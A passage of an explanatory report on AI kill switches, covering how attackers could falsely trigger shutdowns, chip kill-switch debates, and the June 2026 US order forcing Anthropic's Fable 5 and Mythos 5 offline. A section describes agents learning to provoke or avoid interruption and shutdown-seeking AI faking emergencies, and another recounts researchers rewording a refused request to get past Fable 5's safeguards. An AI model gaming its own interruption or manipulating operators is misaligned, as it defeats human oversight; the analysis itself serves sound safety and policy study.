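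Automation bias was less common in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice in pathology, which found it in only about 7% of cases by its strictest measure. That figure is hard to compare with the pilots' behaviour, because a pilot who ignores a fire warning may be risking everyone on board, a threat that advice on a tissue sample doesn't carry. The alarm that leads to an AI shutdown is probably more like the fire warning.

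The pathology experiment also tested time pressure. A time limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but seemed to make it more severe. Participants gave the AI's advice more weight when they had to hurry, and their performance fell further than the time limit alone would explain.

The timing of advice may also matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, discusses two earlier experiments in which participants tended to follow a recommendation shown at the start, but tended to keep their own decision if they had made it before the recommendation arrived. Time pressure may have contributed to both tendencies. A third experiment suggested that giving the recommendation first might offer a better balance of speed and accuracy. An operator who receives an alert that opens with advice to suspend a model may therefore decide quickly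 and be slow to reconsider.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving an alarm is designed to favour stopping. That is easy to defend in research, where a mistaken stop delays an experiment, but it would be harder to defend for a model that hospitals depend on, where a tired engineer who ran out of time would have to suspend the service.

### Misread instructions and second-hand reports

In the Hawaii case, the incoming supervisor knew about the drill but misunderstood whom it covered, because the only notice was a conversation at the start of a shift. A similar mistake could easily happen at an AI company. An engineer told to "take the new model down" might not know whether that means the version released that morning or every recent version, or whether it applies to one customer or all of them. Someone in a hurry may pick the broadest reading because it seems safest. A written instruction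 that names the version, the customers and the duration leaves much less to guess.

The officer who sent the alert also acted on a phone report without checking it with the supposed source, Pacific Command, which could have said at once that there was no launch. A real missile would have left very little time for that call, so the officer's haste is understandable if they believed the recording. An AI developer may have more options if a third party reports that a customer is using its model to attack a water company. It can suspend the account named in the report and keep the service running for everyone else while it contacts the water company.

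## How could an attacker trigger someone else's kill switch?

An attacker can stop someone else's system by using the login of a person entitled to stop it, forging the stop signal, faking evidence of an emergency, or posing as an authority whose orders the operator has to follow. For example, a report that a customer is using a model to attack a water company may be an honest mistake or a lie told by someone who wants the model switched off. The best-known precedents come from a car dealership, a railway, a petrochemical plant and police requests for customer data. They show how such attacks work but are a poor guide to how likely anyone is to try them on an AI service.

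### A former colleague's password

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold with GPS devices that could stop them from starting, which helped it repossess cars when buyers fell behind on payments. In early 2010, customers began calling because their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reported that police had arrested Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old former employee, and charged him with a felony breach of computer security. Police said he had used a former colleague's password to reach more than 100 cars. Some owners had to pay for tow trucks, and they lost wages because they couldn't get to work.

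The dealership had closed Ramos-Lopez's own account when it laid him off, according to a *Wired* report quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010). The intruder first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and worked through it in alphabetical order. The software carried out every command because each came from a valid login.

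The dealership first blamed mechanical faults, although staff had noticed odd changes to their records since mid-February, including a car buyer's name changed to that of the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. An AI developer whose model suddenly stopped might also spend the first hour looking for a bug instead of an attacker.

A current employee authorized to stop a model doesn't need anyone else's password, and would know which kind of stop takes longest to reverse. Limits like the ones Amazon put on its server-removal tool after the 2017 outage would slow down a careless engineer, who would notice the mistake on reaching the limit. They would also slow down a saboteur, but a saboteur can spend weeks looking for a way around them.

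### A signal that anyone could send

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast an emergency stop signal, known as radio-stop, to trains near the Polish city of Szczecin. The signal activates the emergency brakes of trains that receive it. According to Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways*, at least 20 trains were stopped and the disruption lasted for hours. More stoppages followed that weekend, in four provinces altogether.

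According to the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, cited in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*, the radio system has no encryption or authentication (a check on who sent a message). A train therefore can't distinguish a dispatcher's signal from a stranger's, so the attackers did not have to break into anything.

The missing check also makes it harder to find out who is responsible. The intruders played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over the railway's radio, and a Polish security official, Stanisław Żaryn, described the incidents as part of a Russian effort to destabilise the country. Police then arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, whom prosecutors accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. One was reportedly a police officer. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland’s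 train system* (2023) cites a leading cybersecurity website's view that the affair was most likely a prank. Żaryn said that another incident had happened after the arrests, according to TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023), so the two men can't have been the only people doing it.

The railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn traces the decision to introduce radio-stop to a crash in August 1980. A freight train left Otłoczyn without permission and headed towards an oncoming passenger train. The dispatchers knew that the two would collide but had no means of stopping either, and 67 people died. Radio-stop works at once and without a password, which is what those dispatchers needed.

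Poland had known about this weakness for years. The magazine quotes a report by state auditors, published about five years before the 2023 stoppages, which found that unauthorised use of the signal was rising every year. The railway company did little more than log the cases and try to identify the culprits, which the railway guards rarely managed to do. The misuse continued after 2023. In April 2025 the Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who it said had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. The agency said these stops had risked a large-scale disaster, whereas the rail operator had said in 2023 that the Szczecin stoppages did not endanger passengers.

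An AI service that accepted stop commands without checking the sender would have the same weakness. Checking the sender protects a switch that acts on a command, but it does less for a system that stops when a permission message fails to arrive, because an attacker only has to block the message, not forge one.

### An emergency that never happened

Anyone who can send requests to a model or email its developer can try to fake an emergency. The attacker might imitate the traffic of a cyberattack, report a break-in that never happened, or pass off a staged demonstration as proof of a dangerous new ability. The developer's staff then stop the service themselves, in good faith and with their own logins. The Hawaii drill may have had the same effect by accident, if the officer who sent the alert really believed the recording.

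The false positive rates that developers measure show how often ordinary customers set off the alarm by chance. Even a rate of one in a thousand offers no assurance against an attacker, who is trying to set it off and can keep trying. The developer would need to measure separately how much effort that takes.

Human review makes the attack harder. But if reviewers have only half an hour to disprove an alarm, as at OpenAI, a fake needs to hold up for only that long. Goryachev (2026) quotes the company as eventually aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would save time in a real emergency, but an attacker would then have to fool only the software.

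The best defence is probably a narrow response, in which the developer suspends only the accounts that produce the alarming traffic. An attacker who fakes an attack from their own account then locks out only themselves. To take the model away from everyone, they would have to make the danger seem to come from the model itself or from hundreds of customers at once, which takes more work and leaves more evidence.

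Faked alarms can also help an attacker who doesn't want a shutdown. Staff who have investigated ten hoaxes in a month may raise the alarm threshold or respond more slowly to the next alarm, and the attacker can then launch a real attack.

### Orders from someone who is not the government

Large companies have obeyed forged official requests. In the United States, the police can ask a technology company for a customer's data without a court order when someone's life is in immediate danger. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in 2021 in response to forged emergency requests. The security journalist Brian Krebs explained that month how criminals broke into police email accounts and sent such requests from them, so that the messages came from genuine police addresses. The recipients had to weigh the chance of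 a forgery against the chance that someone would die while they checked.

A forged order to shut down an AI model would put staff under similar pressure. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes a real government order that led to a worldwide shutdown in June 2026, so a forged one would no longer seem far-fetched. But a developer could check such an order more easily than the companies could check the forged data requests. Data requests can come from thousands of police forces, while very few officials could plausibly order a model offline, so the developer can agree on a phone number with each of them beforehand and call it to confirm an order.

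A bill now before Congress would create a new kind of order that attackers could forge. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would allow the secretary of homeland security to order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill sets out no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. The company would have to confirm to the secretary that it had complied, which would expose a forgery, but only after the model was off.

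Software can be even easier to deceive than people, as Perez's example of the agent that obeyed a stranger shows.

### Shutdowns caused by tampering

An attacker who interferes with a safety system may cause a shutdown by accident. In 2017, intruders used malware called TRITON to attack the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers are separate from the ordinary control system and shut the process down when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported in December 2017 that the intruders had tried to reprogram the controllers. Some controllers detected that their redundant processors no longer held matching code, so they went into a safe state and stopped the process.

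FireEye thought the intruders had probably caused this shutdown by accident while working on a way to do physical damage. The same access might have let them disable the controllers, so that the plant would have kept running through a real emergency. *MIT Technology Review* later reported that the plant had already shut down once that June. The operators blamed a mechanical fault and brought in investigators only after the second shutdown, in August.

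The controllers stopped the plant because their code was no longer reliable, which is how a fail-closed system should behave. But this design lets an attacker cause a stop by damaging the safety system, without learning how to give it a command. OpenAI's Control Room is also fail-closed, so anyone able to disable it could halt the company's research jobs. Engineers who restart after such a halt need to know whether the safety system failed on its own or someone sabotaged it. If they wrongly assume a fault, they restore the service with the intruder still inside.

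### Who would gain from it

An outage of one afternoon may not earn an extortionist much. A victim will pay only to prevent the next one, so the attacker needs access that survives the first attack, or a fake trigger that the developer can't learn to recognise. Timing can increase the ransom, because a bank has more reason to pay if it loses its fraud screening on the busiest shopping day of the year than on a quiet Sunday.

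By triggering a rival's kill switch, a competitor could win customers who no longer trust the stopped service. Stealing a login to do this would be reckless, since discovery could hurt the competitor far more than the shutdown would help it. Sending exaggerated evidence to a regulator is safer, because the competitor can always claim to have been worried about the public. Officials still can't simply ignore reports from rivals, because people who build similar models may be the first to spot a real danger.

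A hostile state may care more about when a shutdown happens than how long it lasts. If hospitals, banks and power companies use a model to detect intruders, taking it offline for an hour could help a larger attack go undetected. A government might also want to slow down a rival country's research, or make its technology look unreliable. The Polish railway carries Western aid to Ukraine, so Russia had an obvious reason to stop trains there, but no published information establishes that the arrested men were working for Russia.

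Aggrieved employees mostly want revenge, but some may act on principle. For example, an engineer may be convinced that a model is dangerous when managers disagree. If the engineer is right, stopping the model without permission breaks the rules but isn't a wrongful shutdown.

Not every attacker thinks that far ahead. A manager at the Austin dealership believed Ramos-Lopez had seen the attack as a harmless prank. Defences designed for a rational attacker, such as making an attack unprofitable, won't deter someone who does it for fun.

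### Is a mandated kill switch a backdoor?

Critics of H.R. 9917 argue that a law requiring kill switches would help all these attackers. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls such a switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose and that intruders will try to exploit. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, warns of "new risks and dangers" for the infrastructure the US economy depends on.

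The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for phones and similar equipment, and the US government introduced it in 1993. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which an agency could use to decrypt the call if it had obtained that chip's key. In 1994 a researcher found a serious flaw in the design.

The CyberScoop piece acknowledges a limit to the comparison. The Clipper Chip threatened the confidentiality of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. An attacker who exploits a weakness in encryption can read messages for years without the victim knowing. The harm from triggering a kill switch is sudden and may be severe, but it is obvious immediately, so the developer can start to undo the damage.

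The flaw also fits the argument less well than critics suggest, because it let users evade the government's backdoor, whereas the CyberScoop piece describes it as letting unauthorised parties exploit that backdoor. Matt Blaze, the AT&T researcher who found the flaw, explained it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip checked the access field with a code of only 16 bits (65,536 possible values), so a user could try random fields until a false one passed. The user then had strong encryption that the government couldn't unlock. The equivalent for a kill switch would be a system that appears to comply with a stop order but keeps running. Clipper is therefore better evidence that a mandated control can fail when the government needs it than that outsiders will take it over.

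Supporters of a mandate can also reply that hosted models already have the supposed backdoor. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests whenever it likes, and OpenAI built Control Room though no law required it. H.R. 9917 would require companies to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. The secretary could order a company to use these powers, but its own staff would carry out the order. The bill does not give the government a password, a key or a connection to the servers. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, likewise says that developers would maintain the capability and the department could order its use.

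This answers the charge that the bill requires a secret way in, but some risk remains. A large developer's controls may be split among teams, with one able to suspend accounts, another to withdraw a model and a third to shut down servers. A company that must prove it can stop everything quickly has a reason to combine those controls, and an attacker would then need only one login instead of three. The Austin intruder could disable so many cars only because a single account gave access to all of them.

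If hundreds of companies buy the same tool for stopping their AI agents, and the supplier can operate it remotely, an attacker who breaks into the supplier's systems could stop the agents at all of those companies.

The bill could also lead to new connections between companies and the government. It would allow officials to use audits, inspections or telemetry (data that a system sends automatically) to verify that a company had complied. A feed that only carries data out can't be used to stop a model, but engineers would have to build it so that nobody could send commands back through it. The bill leaves such details to later rules.

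### Kill switches inside chips

The objection is much stronger for chips. A developer can already stop its own servers, but chipmakers don't ordinarily have a way to switch off a processor they have sold. A law that required one would create a remote path where none existed.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, says that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". At the time, American lawmakers wanted the company to track its chips, and China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain whether they contained hidden access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but its technical argument doesn't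 depend on that.

The argument is that one control built into every chip is a single point of failure. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres, so a stolen key could affect far more than AI. Owners can't update the hardware to remove a flaw, as they could with a program. Reber's post compares a chip kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The Austin dealership had a similar control, and the intruder reached about 100 of the 1,100 cars on a list. An attacker could reach millions of processors through a switch common to a whole generation of chips, unless its designers gave each chip or customer a separate key.

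Some of the debate about chips concerns the Chip Security Act, which does not require a kill switch. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to countries such as China. The CyberScoop piece claims that it "mandates a kill switch for the semiconductors themselves", but more recent accounts differ. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, writes that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the system would show where the chips are but could not disable any that had been diverted.

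The confusion may come from the original text of the Chip Security Act. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said that the version introduced in May 2025 left open the possibility of further measures, including remote kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The amended version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections of the building where the chips are supposed to be, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

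By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Korea Times reported in November that the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland writes that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, as it has done every year for half a century.

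Location tracking carries a smaller risk than a kill switch. Someone who can falsify a location report could make a legitimate data centre look like a smuggler's. That alone would start an investigation rather than a shutdown, but the danger would grow if a chip's permission to run depended on the report. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose a rule next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae. Anyone who controlled the licence server, or could block access to it, would then have something very like a kill switch.

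Reber's post had defended optional software under the customer's control. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre processors must use its Fleet Intelligence software, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reported. Eastland notes that the software can track where processors are for US government audits. Fleet Intelligence is not secret, and nothing in these reports suggests that it can turn a chip off, but it gives an attacker another remote system to target.

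### When the AI system sets off the alarm

An AI system could also trigger its own kill switch. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University raised this possibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They looked for a way to keep a learning agent from learning to "prevent (or seek!)" interruption (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence*).

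An agent that learns from rewards tends to repeat whatever has earned it a good score. It may therefore learn to avoid interruptions that lower its score and to provoke ones that spare it a bad score. For example, a warehouse robot might lose points for every parcel it drops, while its operators halt it whenever it wobbles. It might then learn to wobble as it approaches a heavy parcel, which would look like a fault to the operators.

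Orseau and Armstrong showed that whether interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on its learning method. One standard method, Sarsa, estimates the value of an action partly from what the agent does next, so a forced stop affects the estimate. Another, Q-learning, uses the next action it rates highest, even if the operator prevented the agent from taking it. They proved that under certain conditions interruptions don't bias what a Q-learning agent eventually learns, and they adapted Sarsa so that the same is true of it. Their proofs concern much simpler agents than the ones companies now build from language models.

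In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose deliberately building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have little reason to gather power or protect itself over the long term. If it became capable of escaping its controls, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would warn its developers that it had become dangerous.

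In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues had already identified the main difficulty, which is that a system that prefers to be shut down has a reason to manipulate people into doing it, for instance by frightening them. Goldstein and Robinson think developers can overcome it. If they are wrong, the system might fake an emergency, and the resulting shutdown would be wrongful. It might also cause a real emergency, and then the operators would be right to shut it down even though that was its goal.

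## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The public evidence for an emergency is weak. The order was much too broad, and Anthropic had no fair way to contest it. Nobody has proven that officials wanted to punish the company.

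### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

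The government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the release date several times and nobody had objected.

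On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

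The two sides describe Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

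Some accounts describe the government's notice as verbal and others as written because the order was written, but Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak. The 90-minute deadline applied to the demand by phone. Lutnick's letter arrived nearly three hours after that deadline and took effect immediately. The 90-minute figure comes only from Anthropic's side, and the two sides still disagree about whether officials had clearly asked the company to act before 1 p.m.

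### How an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic also needed a licence to serve, for example, a French engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

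The government lifted the ban in stages:

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to selected partners | Anthropic releases it to the public |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows an approved list of organisations to use it | Still off |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | The government lifts the export controls |
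| 1 July | Anthropic announces that access is restored | Anthropic restores it worldwide |

The partial return on 26 June also covered the foreign employees of the approved organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

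Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the disruption to users continued after the models came back.

### What the shutdown did to users, defenders and allies

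Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure counts the people who could use it, and few can have depended on it after three days. One customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, claimed serious harm. It sued the government on 23 June, saying that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, although software that called Fable 5 automatically might have stopped working until someone redirected it.

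Security teams in Project Glasswing had fewer alternatives, because they were using Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5's safeguards would block. Teams on Lutnick's list lost access to the model for two weeks, and others waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for more of its American and international partners.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. No one appears to have documented a successful cyberattack or a patient injury resulting from the outage, so the harm to defenders and hospitals was mostly lost time and added risk.

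The political reaction was stronger. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Just Security points out that the order contrasts awkwardly with a memorandum the White House had issued a week earlier. The memorandum directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend, but the order made Anthropic disable systems on which America's allies depended.

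These harms would be acceptable if they had prevented something worse. Judging the order means asking whether the danger was real, the scope right, the process fair and the motive proper. These are separate questions because a real danger does not excuse an unfair process, and a hostile official can still be right about a danger.

### Was the danger real?

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, has given the most detailed independent account of Amazon's report. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked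 the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

The researchers did get past a safeguard, because Fable 5 refused one request and then did much of the same work when they reworded it. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, since defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, but that goes slightly too far. The importance of the bypass depends on how much the researchers gained by it.

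Anthropic says they gained very little. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. As a safety margin, the company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In its view, the reported technique got into this margin but stayed well short of the dangerous abilities that the classifiers are meant to block.

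More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine's *Fix this code*. Their request is less informative than it sounds because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report.

The government's case is stronger if it doesn't rest on those bugs. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If researchers could get past one safeguard by changing a few words, a determined attacker might get past the rest. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.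 *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees the central disagreement as which test to apply. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, while a government may restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, whatever other models can do. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, because no one can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. But almost every leading model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. Officials told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. That answers the charge of inconsistency only if the jailbreak unlocked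 abilities at that level, which Anthropic and Moussouris deny.

Officials may have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source who said the government suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House also said it had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations, and the evidence behind the suspicion is not public. If Chinese access was the main concern, a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique would not have resolved it, yet the government lifted the controls soon after Anthropic built one.

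Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. No CAISI assessment supporting the order appears to be public. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's view is known only through the company.

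The available evidence therefore shows that a powerful model had a minor flaw in its safeguards, but not that there was an emergency. A classified assessment could change that conclusion.

### Was the scope right?

Even if the danger was as grave as Sacks claimed, the order restricted far more than it needed to. The flaw Amazon reported was in Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also barred foreign access to Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do more than the jailbreak allowed. The ban covered close allies and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that barring those employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

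Officials could have restricted Fable 5 alone until Anthropic had a better classifier. Sacks says they first asked for something close to this, while the Anthropic source says officials demanded the removal of both models on the 1 p.m. call. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the wider shutdown and bears some responsibility for it. Even then, its refusal to withdraw one model would be a poor reason to restrict the other.

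The staged return also suggests that a narrower order was possible. On 26 June the department gave named organisations and their foreign staff access, so it could have exempted trusted users of Mythos 5 from the start. A temporary rule sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 might have been enough for Fable 5, whose other abilities were not in dispute.

Acting broadly may be justified in the first few hours, before anyone knows how far a jailbreak reaches, but the justification weakens each day. By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff were already meeting officials, yet most users of Fable 5 had to wait another two weeks for access.

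### Was the process fair?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. BIS normally changes those rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, but an "is informed" letter lets it privately tell one company that a particular export now requires a licence, effective immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

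The regulations can apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

These rules may not apply to a hosted model. Fable 5 users send prompts and receive replies, but never get the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of technology is "a considerable stretch", because BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay also argues that it was odd for Lutnick to restrict people from everywhere under a provision about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia.

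Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a reply that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered such access. No court has settled the question, because Legion dropped its lawsuit.

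A lawful order can still be unfair. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. There was no hearing before or after the order, no published standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet, and no deadline for the department to review its decision. The licence requirement applied "until further notice". The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an application does not let the company dispute the basis for the order. Kessler confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to.

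On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what technical evidence supported the order, whether Anthropic had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A company should be able to learn most of this from the order itself.

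The best defence of the process is that officials who believe attackers can already use a jailbreak can't wait for a hearing before acting. But they could have given written reasons within a day and held a hearing within a week. They had also spent hours on the phone with Anthropic, so they had time to send it the evidence.

Anthropic did not object to a government kill switch in principle. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory independent testing of advanced models. According to Rozenshtein, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if the tests found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

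There was also no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. After the ban, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would give officials a firmer basis for action than one company's warning, but it needs outside scrutiny because the companies drafting it sell the models it would be applied to.

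### Was the motive proper?

Suspicion about the government's motive comes mainly from Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted contract terms letting it use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, notes that the government had never applied this label to an American company before.

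Two courts reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, published by Formosa Deportiva, reports that she found officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly for criticising the government and had no real grounds to think the company would sabotage its model.

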